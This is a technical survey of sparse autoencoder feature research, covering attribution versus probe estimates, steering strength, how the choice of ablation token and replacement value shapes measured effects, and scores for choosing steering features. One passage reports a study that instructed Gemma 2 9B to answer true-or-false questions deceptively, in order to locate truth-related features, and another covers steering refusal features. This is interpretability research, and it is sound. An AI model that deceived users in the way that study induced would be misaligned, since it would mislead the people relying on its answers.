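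Average activations are also a limited guide to an intervention's effect when the edit varies between prompts. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 10 and a slope of −1 on one prompt, and an activation of 0 and a slope of 3 on another. Multiplying its average activation of 5 by its average slope of 1 suggests that ablation will lower the output by 5. But removing the feature raises the output by 10 on the first prompt and does nothing on the second, for an average increase of 5. Guo and colleagues split each ablation's attribution into a part based on averages and a correction for how activation and slope vary together. The correction was the larger part for 17% to 52% of the features, depending on the model, and reversed the sign for 4% to 26%.

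### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, doing arithmetic and completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. They chose features using 7,063 prompts, then used another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer, which they expressed in standard deviations within each task.

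To test the probes fairly, the researchers fitted them within the groups described above, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts at once would mostly pick up differences in the answers and in prompt length. For most analyses, they used only groups with at least three prompts.

To find candidate features, Guo and colleagues applied a method from *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) to each feature's average activation over a prompt. The method is meant for correlated predictors. It converts them into independent ones, measures how much each of these helps to predict the outcome, and divides the credit among the original predictors. If two predictors are almost perfectly correlated, each gets about half the credit, even if the outcome depends on only one of them. Du and colleagues intend the scores to show which predictors carry a signal, not how much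 each one adds to the others.

For the selected features, the effect of a small push, as measured by the gradient, was much smaller than the probe's coefficient. The median ratio of effect to coefficient was between 2.8% and 4.6% in the four models.

Coefficients estimated from small groups of prompts are noisy, and noise alone could make them too large. To check this, the researchers simulated the results expected if the true coefficients had equalled the attributions. The median ratio would have been between 7% and 23%, and none of 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median as low as the one in the real data. However, noise could explain most of the cases where the probe and the attribution had opposite signs. The signs disagreed in 27 of the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero.

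Curvature and omitted variables both contributed a lot to the gap. The probe measures how far the model's vector extends along a feature's decoder direction, and the researchers estimate that other directions predict about 99% of the variation in this measurement for a typical feature. When the measurement rises, much else in the vector changes too, so the effect attributed to the feature includes the effects of these omitted variables.

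The researchers also ablated features one at a time on held-out prompts. In the cases where ablation had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe does worse than chance because it uses only the last token. Features often fire earlier in the prompt and are off at the end. The probe then predicts no change, which the researchers count as a wrong sign. The gap between the two methods is therefore partly due to the probe's restriction to one token.

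Reading every token helps only partly. When Guo and colleagues averaged the readings over the whole prompt, the probe almost never missed an ablation entirely, but it still predicted effects typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution. The predicted sign disagreed with the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases.

In some models, the gradient estimates predicted the signs of the actual ablation effects better than their sizes. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

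### Steering at one and five maximum activations

For very small pushes, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. In one test, it was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This suggests that the code is correct, but it isn't very informative about steering, because these pushes typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

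The more useful test used pushes of one, two and five times each feature's maximum activation. At one times the maximum, the attribution had the same sign as the measured effect for about 95% to 98% of the features chosen by the dependence-aware score, and it was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was for at least 98%. The measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of features. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65% to 74%. The attribution was still nearly always closer than the probe coefficient, but that is weak evidence that it was accurate.

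The maximum in this test is a feature's largest activation on the evaluation prompts, not its global maximum. If a feature reaches 40 somewhere on the web but only 2 on these prompts, steering by one global maximum is a change twenty times as large as steering by the maximum used here, and well beyond the range where the attribution worked. So the results don't show that one global maximum is a safe unit for steering.

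Each measurement also combined a forward and a backward push by taking half the difference between their effects, which can hide errors in each direction. If the output is $F(a) = a + a^2$ and $a$ starts at zero, a push of 1 raises the output by 2 and a push of −1 leaves it unchanged. Half the difference is 1, which matches the prediction from the slope at zero, even though the forward push had twice the predicted effect. When someone steers in only one direction, that prediction may therefore fail at smaller pushes than these percentages suggest.

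Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide a way to detect this kind of error. If an edit changes the vector by $\delta$, the largest part of the error is normally $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. They divide its size by that of the original estimate:

$$R = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert \nabla F \cdot \delta \rvert}.$$

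In the example, $R = 1$, so the error is as large as the estimate. Doubling the steering strength quadruples the numerator of $R$ but doubles the denominator, so $R$ grows in proportion to steering strength. An estimate with an expected error of 10% when steering at the feature's maximum activation would have an expected error of 50% at five times that maximum.

The feature's own activation function does little to predict the error. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. In three model families, that curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the edited component and almost uncorrelated with it. They correct the estimate with one more backward pass, or split a large edit into small steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested ordinary model components such as attention heads, not autoencoder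 features.

Larger pushes also changed which feature was the best choice. For the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidate features, Guo and colleagues counted how often each score ranked the feature with the strongest response per unit of push first. The attribution did so in all 28 when the push was one standard deviation of the feature's reading. At one maximum activation, it did so in 16, compared with 3 for the dependence-aware score and 1 for the probe. At five times the maximum, it did so in only 5, when choosing at random would give about 3.3.

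The results differed slightly for the total effect of the push. At five times the maximum, multiplying the attribution score by the size of the push ranked the right feature first in 10 cases, and using the probe score instead did so in 8. A feature with a high maximum gets a larger push in this experiment, so the maximum could look like a good predictor of steering effects only because it sets the size of the push.

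### Choosing features to ablate

In a final experiment, Guo and colleagues compared six rules for choosing up to ten features per task. Four of them ranked features by correlation with the output, a rank test, the difference in average activation between prompts with high and low outputs, or the probe coefficient. The other two were the dependence-aware score and attribution. The researchers ablated each set of features on held-out prompts and measured the size of the average change in the output:

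| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Difference in averages | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Dependence-aware score | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |

Attribution beat correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient on all 28 combinations of model and task. But on Gemma 2 2B, the dependence-aware score had a larger average effect than attribution, and the simple difference in averages was about as good. Across all four models, attribution led the dependence-aware score by 0.49, but the 95% interval allowing for variation between tasks ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so a different set of tasks could have reversed the result.

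The design of the comparison also favoured attribution. The attribution rule was designed to select the set of features with the largest combined effect in one direction, which is almost exactly what the experiment measured. The other rules ranked features individually, so they could select some that raised the output and others that lowered it, and these effects would partly cancel. A fairer test would have let every rule select features with effects in the same direction.

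The proof covers maximum activation, but none of the six rules used it, so the experiment can't show how it would have ranked among them. It might have done better than the probe coefficient, which often picked features that rarely fired on the held-out prompts. The researchers designed this comparison, and the steering tests in units of maximum activation, after seeing their main results. They had planned the single-feature ablations and the smallest steering test in advance.

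In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked features by how much a small change in each feature's activation would shift the difference between the "True" and "False" logits, averaging the size of the effect regardless of its direction. The correlation between this ranking and the features' average activation was only 0.07, so the answer was hardly more likely to be sensitive to highly active features than to others. The correlation would probably be higher for attribution, which also takes the activation into account.

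Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with an existing probe for truth. The top 100 features in this ranking included only 12 of the 100 with the largest slopes. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

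Activation data did improve the choice of features. When the researchers ranked features by both activation and alignment with the probe, ablating the top 16 changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for alignment alone. A feature can align perfectly with the probe but be inactive on these questions, so alignment alone can select features whose ablation does nothing.

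## Testing a feature only where it fires hardest

A feature can fire at hundreds of tokens, and ablating it can have a different effect at each one. To measure a single ablation effect per feature, researchers have to choose a token, and they often choose the peak token, where the feature activates most strongly. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng take the Neuronpedia passage that activates a feature most, cut it off at the peak token, set the feature to zero there and measure how the prediction of the next token changes.

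Testing a feature at its peak should make an effect easiest to detect, because zero-ablation subtracts the longest vector there, but it also makes features harder to compare fairly. Liu and Deng tested features whose decoder directions favour a coherent group of tokens. Removing one changed the logit of the token it most favours by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, whereas removing a control feature at the same position changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The controls had decoder directions of similar length, but Liu and Deng didn't match their activations to those of the tested features, and only the tested feature was sure to be at its peak. Part of the gap may therefore come from subtracting a longer vector.

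### How the autoencoder determines the test token

Suppose a feature fires at two tokens, with activations of 9.0 and 8.8 in one autoencoder and 8.7 and 9.1 in another. In both autoencoders, ablating the feature has an effect of 0.1 at the first token and 0.4 at the second. A researcher who tests only the peak token will measure 0.1 in the first autoencoder and 0.4 in the second, and may conclude that the feature matters four times as much in the second, even though its effect at each token is the same in both.

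Valentin Noël studies this problem in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. One experiment uses six autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma models. All six were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B but differ in size and sparsity. Noël paired features from different autoencoders whose decoder directions were each other's nearest match, then checked whether the two features had the same peak token. Only 30% to 48% of pairs did, depending on which two autoencoders were compared.

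Features with more similar decoder directions shared a peak token more often. In the two comparisons that Noël broke down by similarity, about 11% of features with a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6 did so, compared with 52% and 60% of those with a cosine above 0.9. Even features with nearly identical decoder directions often had different peaks, presumably because the encoder determines the activations and similar decoders can come with different encoders.

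For a more controlled comparison, Noël trained six TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and six on Gemma 3 1B. Each set of six started from the same random weights and differed only in choices such as the learning rate, the order of the training text or the number of active features. The shared starting weights let Noël pair features by index. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data but from different random weights share only about 30% of their features.

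On 384 sequences of 512 tokens, two autoencoders from the same set had the same peak token for an average of 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Picking at random from the tokens where each feature fires would give 3.5% for Gemma 2 2B, so agreement there is well above chance but still low. Agreement also falls as the corpus grows, because more text contains more tokens that could be the peak. Going from 96 to 1,536 sequences reduced it from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma 2 2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma 3 1B.

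Some of this disagreement may come from features that drifted apart during training. In the autoencoder with an unconstrained decoder, the median cosine between a feature's final and starting directions was only 0.231. In another autoencoder, Noël held the decoder close to its start, at a cosine of 0.8. If two features started in the same direction and moved by these amounts, the cosine between them would be at most 0.77, and about 0.18 if training moved them in unrelated directions. The Gemma Scope comparison avoids this problem because Noël matched those features after training.

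### Comparing autoencoders at the same tokens

When a feature's effect differs between autoencoders, the cause could be the autoencoders themselves or the tokens where the researcher measured it. To separate the two, Noël measured every feature in all six autoencoders (a crossed design). The quantity of interest is the interaction between feature and autoencoder. Suppose feature 1 has an effect of 4 in autoencoder A and 2 in B, while feature 2 has an effect of 2 in A and 4 in B. Which feature looks more important then depends entirely on the autoencoder. Both features and both autoencoders average 3, so all the variation is interaction.

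Noël measured the effects at up to six tokens per feature, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation. One version of the experiment used each autoencoder's own top tokens. The other used a shared set, chosen so that even the lowest of the six activations was as high as possible. The table shows the interaction as a share of the total variance, for the same features in both versions:

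| Model | Features | Each autoencoder's own top tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

For these features, most of the apparent disagreement between autoencoders came from testing them at different tokens. The 0.0% means the interaction was too small to detect, since Noël's method reports negative estimates as zero.

The rule for choosing shared tokens could have exaggerated the fall, because it favours tokens where the feature is strongly active in all six autoencoders. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which drew candidates from each autoencoder's own top tokens and required only that the feature be active in all six. The interaction stayed at 0.0% in Gemma 2 2B but was 6.3% in Gemma 3 1B, so part of the fall in the smaller model depends on the rule.

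A larger limitation is that only 55% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Gemma 3 1B had suitable shared tokens. With all features included, the interaction at each autoencoder's own top tokens was 18.4% and 24.8%, respectively. Noël regards the measured fall as a lower bound, because the excluded features have less consistent peak tokens. But if six autoencoders never all activate a feature on the same token, they may not have learned the same feature, and their disagreement could be real.

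Both models are from the Gemma family, and Noël trained the autoencoders on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. Released autoencoders can't settle the question because no public collection has the common starting point the experiment needs.

### Variation within a feature

The most important result for maximum activation concerns a single feature in a single autoencoder. In an early run on Gemma 2 2B, Noël split the variance in ablation effects into four parts:

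| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Feature | 16.9% |
| Autoencoder | 3.2% |
| Interaction of feature and autoencoder | 12.5% |
| Token, within one feature and autoencoder | 67.4% |

The effect of ablation varied far more across tokens than across features, even though all the tokens were among the six where that autoencoder activated the feature most. Noël then tried to predict the variation within features from the token's position in the sequence, the size of the activation and its rank among the six, but together these explained only 0.5% of it. Knowing which of the six tokens was the peak therefore barely helped to predict where ablation would have the largest effect.

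The earlier approximation for the Kullback–Leibler divergence suggests why. For a small edit that removes a feature at token $t$, it becomes $\tfrac12 f_t^2 s_t$, where $f_t$ is the feature's activation and $s_t$ is the model's sensitivity to the feature's decoder direction. This sensitivity depends on the surrounding text. An activation of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 gives an effect of 0.5, while an activation of 8 at another token with a sensitivity of 0.1 gives an effect of 3.2.

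The result doesn't show that weak activations matter as much as strong ones. If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of 100 activations is 5.2 on average and the sixth largest is 2.9. The activations on the six tokens would then span less than a twofold range, and none would be typical.

The 67.4% figure is also provisional. It comes from only 96 sequences, and Noël later withdrew the run's main conclusion, about differences between autoencoders, because each autoencoder had been tested on its own top tokens. That flaw affects variation within a single autoencoder much less, but several other patterns Noël found at this corpus size disappeared with more text.

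If the figure is roughly right, testing one token per feature gives a very unreliable ranking. Write $v_F$, $v_I$ and $v_T$ for the feature, interaction and token variances, and suppose that a researcher averages each feature's effect over $n$ tokens. The expected correlation between the scores from two autoencoders is then

$$\frac{v_F}{v_F + v_I + v_T/n}.$$

With the shares in the table, this is 0.42 for six tokens but 0.17 for one. The later experiment gave higher values because it used more text and more consistent features. Switching to shared tokens raised the values further, from 0.738 to 0.869 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.634 to 0.767 in Gemma 3 1B.

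A feature's effect can vary in kind as well as in size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated features of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded the changes in all the logits. Few features pushed the logits in a consistent direction. The effects varied especially widely for features involved in tasks such as copying, where the right answer changes from prompt to prompt.

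A test that looks only at the next token can miss effects on later tokens. Noël found that at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the effect three tokens later was 38% as large as the immediate effect, but only 2% as large at layer 24. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* how training can produce features that don't help predict the next token but do help with later ones. In one of their toy tasks, a model has to note which tokens follow the letter A, even though it can't use that information until much later.

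### What to report

Noël's first recommendation is that researchers state which tokens they used and how many they tested per feature. Noël audited five papers that ablate single features and found no such statement except in the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, who hand-picked their tokens. The audit covers only what papers report, so it can't show how common the peak-token convention is. Noël also seems to have missed one description, because Seonglae Cho and colleagues state in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that they averaged over every token where a feature was active.

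Averaging over all tokens where a feature is active measures its typical effect, including its many weak activations. Li instead drew one token at random from each sequence, excluding the first, and published the random seed. The choice of token therefore doesn't depend on the autoencoder, but a rare feature will be off at most of the chosen tokens. When the question is about a particular task, researchers can choose the token based on that task. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine features together at the last token of prompts that asked Gemma 2 2B to match words to labels. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% after ablating equally active control features.

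Noël also recommends dividing each effect by the length of the vector that ablation subtracts. The median length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth, which is consistent with more frequent features reaching higher peaks. This correction reversed one comparison, between the rarest features of a trained autoencoder and equally rare features of an untrained one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones before the correction and about 1.69 times afterwards. Both differences were statistically significant.

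For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so even after dividing by the length, an edit twice as long has twice the effect. Dividing by the squared length would remove this dependence. Either correction also changes what is measured, from how much a feature contributed to how sensitive the model is to its direction. Someone who wants to know the contribution should keep the original effect and report the length too.

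The third recommendation is to leave out special tokens, such as the start-of-sequence token, before calculating averages, because massive activations at these tokens can dominate the averages. For one Gemma Scope autoencoder, including the first token lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

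Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. In GPT-2, doing so reduced the share of variance along the largest principal component from 97% to 4%, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In Llama 3.1 8B, run without a start-of-sequence token, the share fell only from 98% to 91%, so the remaining tokens need checking too.

Finally, Noël recommends repeating comparisons with different training choices. Features from autoencoders with unconstrained decoders had between 1.007 and 2.297 times the effect of features from autoencoders with decoders held near their random starting values. The ratio depended on which versions Noël compared, so a single comparison could have suggested either no advantage or a large one.

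### Replacing an activation with zero or its average

The measured effect also depends on what replaces the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model component. Most of the evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters comes from attention heads and neurons rather than autoencoder features.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several ways of replacing the outputs of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about John and Mary. The reference method replaced a component's output with its output on a prompt with different names. Zero-ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.590 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.825 for mean-ablation. Replacing the output with whatever constant did the least damage gave the best match, at 0.907.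 For a typical component, that constant did only 11% as much damage as zero-ablation and 33% as much as mean-ablation. Much of the damage from zero-ablation therefore seems to come from giving later layers an unsuitable value, rather than from losing information about the prompt.

The two usual methods give similar results when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports how much accuracy on grammar tests fell under each method. In most models, average activations were near zero, and the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

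For a rare autoencoder feature, the difference between mean-ablation and zero-ablation depends on which tokens the researcher edits. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at one token in every hundred and is otherwise off, so its average is 0.1. At the peak token, mean-ablation lowers the activation to 0.1, which is almost the same as setting it to zero. But if the researcher edits every token, mean-ablation also raises the activation from 0 to 0.1 at the other 99. Those additions total 9.9, as much as the edit removes at the peak.

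In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo and colleagues looked at 548 cases where attribution predicted a noticeable effect from zero-ablation. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the last token of the prompts, so zero-ablation leaves its activation there unchanged, while mean-ablation adds some of the feature.

### Features for single words

Features that respond to a single word are useful test cases because it is clear which output they should affect. Cho and colleagues looked for such features in six models. For the ablation tests, they chose features whose decoder directions closely matched the model's vector for one token. They set each feature to zero wherever it fired and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same autoencoder with similar average activations.

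Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one autoencoder family. But many of the effects were tiny. With the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, the median fall was 0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of a percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median fall was 0.37.

High activation explains only part of these results. In Gemma 2 2B, even the quarter of single-word features with the lowest activations had larger effects than their controls, though the difference grew with activation. The decoder direction explains more. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 1.9, and ablating other features with the most similar directions available lowered it by 1.3.

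A fall in the logit also doesn't prove that the model depends on the feature. Cho and colleagues converted the edited layer's vector directly into a ranking of tokens to see whether the target token fell in rank. In the autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and a related DeepSeek model, 96% to 98% of the features could be removed without the token falling beyond about twice its original rank. The figure was 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Other features in the Llama autoencoders apparently carry much of the same information.

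The results also depend on how many features are active per token. In TopK autoencoders for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the average fall in the logit shrank from 0.152 with 25 active features per token to 0.036 with 100. Each feature presumably carries less of the information when more are active, so the same word can seem to depend on a single feature in one autoencoder and hardly on any single feature in another.

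Information can also be spread over several tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, points out that when an ablation removes information at one token, the model can recover it from others. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to, so they used steering instead.

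## Features that detect and features that drive the output

The text that activates a sparse autoencoder feature most strongly shows what triggers the feature, but not how it affects the output. A feature's trigger and its effect can differ because the encoder and decoder have separate weights.

To see how, take a ReLU feature that is on, with encoder weights $w$ and decoder direction $d$. If the residual stream changes by a small amount $\delta$, the feature's activation changes by $w\cdot\delta$. Through this feature, the output measure $F$ then changes by about

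$$(w\cdot\delta)\,(d\cdot\nabla F).$$

How strongly a feature activates depends on the encoder, while how much each unit of activation changes the output depends on the decoder and the later layers. Either can be large while the other is close to zero, and the maximum activation measures only the first.

### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues score what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the output. They first apply the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction. This technique skips the remaining layers and converts the direction into one score per token, using the weights that normally turn the model's final vector into logits. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, $\ell$.

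For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and collect the peak token from each. If $T$ is this set of peak tokens, the score is the share of them that appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest as the next word. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

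$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is nearly 1 for any token near the top, and the listed tokens are usually very unlikely without steering. The output score is therefore close in practice to the probability of the best listed token after steering.

A layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 has variants of "primary" on its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered the model strongly with this feature, it repeated "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer 22 feature has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, but at a higher strength the model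 only repeated "hair".

The "primary" feature clearly affects the output, but its output score is very low because the score is based only on the feature's own list. The score also depends on the logit lens fairly summarising what a decoder direction does. Later layers can transform the direction, and some effects, such as a change of tone, may not favour any particular set of 20 tokens.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the first half of each model, where output scores were close to zero. The last third showed the opposite pattern, and both scores tended to be low in between. Steering the few features that scored high on both often produced words that commonly accompany their top tokens. For example, steering a feature whose first top token is "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

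The input score is based on the tokens where a feature activates most strongly, so it is high when the feature's top passages match its vocabulary list. Someone who picks a feature because its top passages all contain the right word may therefore get an early-layer feature that steers the output poorly.

### Steering before and after filtering

Arad and colleagues first measured steering by counting how many listed tokens appeared in 20 tokens of generated text. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. Keeping every feature from the later layers gave about 0.8, so part of the gain comes from choosing later layers. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list.

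AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept ($C$), addresses the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($L$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{L}}.$$

If any rating is zero, the harmonic mean is zero too, so a push too weak to introduce the concept scores no better than one that turns the text into nonsense. The table shows scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The figures in the first, fifth and sixth rows come from the paper in which Wu and colleagues introduced the benchmark.

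| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, comparing their filtered scores with the original results. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the improvement was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the original because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. In either case, filtering did not cause that part of the gain.

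Filtering also makes the benchmark easier. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature at each layer, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average, whereas the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept. The filtered scores show how well the remaining features steer, but they don't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature was removed.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

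If top-activating text were a good guide to a feature's effect, autoencoders with easily described features should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 autoencoders on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate the feature. They scored steering with the AxBench procedure, using 100 features per autoencoder.

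The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. These comparisons are between whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether a more interpretable feature steers better than others in the same autoencoder.

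Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose features that doesn't involve a vocabulary list. They compute a quantity called token confidence from the model's $k$ most likely next tokens,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\log p_j,$$

and measure how much it changes when they amplify a feature. They then rank features by the size of the change, regardless of its direction.

They interpret a fall in $C_k$ as a sharper prediction, but $C_k$ can also rise when the prediction gets sharper. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give $C_k = 1.04$. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.05, the model is much more confident in the first token, but $C_k$ rises to 1.55 because the second token is now so unlikely. This doesn't affect the ranking, which ignores the sign of the change. But a large change in $C_k$ shows only that the feature changes the prediction a lot, and the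 new prediction may have nothing to do with the intended concept.

| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71–80% here, which supports the idea behind the score on autoencoders that a different team trained. Token confidence did better. Wang and colleagues report an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. They also sorted features into tiers by token confidence and kept the tier that tested best for each autoencoder, which favours token confidence if they didn't do the same for the output score.

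After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, and the 95% interval included zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't matter for the best steering features, but this correlation uses each autoencoder's percentage improvement, not its final score. Suppose one autoencoder improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. Both improve by 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the improvement, yet the more interpretable autoencoder has twice the final steering score.

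### Predictions from the weights

The output score and token confidence both require running the model with each feature amplified. Two 2026 papers make predictions from the weights alone.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng predict which tokens activate a feature by comparing its encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens. They predict which tokens the feature promotes by applying the logit lens to its decoder direction. A feature passes their test if its top tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and a few tokens dominate the list.

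On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 passed, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, almost no features in the early layers passed on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, the pass rate was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but varying the thresholds barely changed the pattern on the output side.

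The difference probably arises because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses two separate sets. This may limit the input score, which Arad and colleagues tested only on Gemma 2. An early Gemma feature that responds to "primary" and writes a similar direction back will have "primary" on its vocabulary list. In Llama, a feature with the same trigger might have no coherent list, so its input score would be low even if it fired only on "primary".

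Liu and Deng ablated features at the tokens where they activated most strongly, and all of these features had already passed the output-side test. They affected the logit of their top token more than the controls did in 88–100% of pairs, though differences in activation between the features and the controls may explain part of this. The experiment tests whether a feature affects a predicted token, which is easier than steering a whole passage towards a concept.

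Some features influence the output without promoting particular tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* also uses the weights of the next layer's attention heads to predict which features change where those heads attend. Removing a feature predicted to change what a token attends to typically affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control. For features predicted to make a token receive more attention, the typical ratio was 9 to 37. Such a feature could be essential to a task and still have an output score close to zero.

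Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, try to predict how hard someone will have to push a feature. They chose features related to refusing harmful requests and recorded the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B$ is the refusal rate on 100 prompts. Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones.

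Features in denser neighbourhoods usually needed a smaller $\alpha^*$. The strongest rank correlation between density and $\alpha^*$ was −0.546, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At two layers of Gemma 2 2B it was −0.288 and −0.512, but at a third, close to the output, there was no clear relationship. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were about −0.2. Using similarity to the nearest neighbour instead of density gave broadly similar results.

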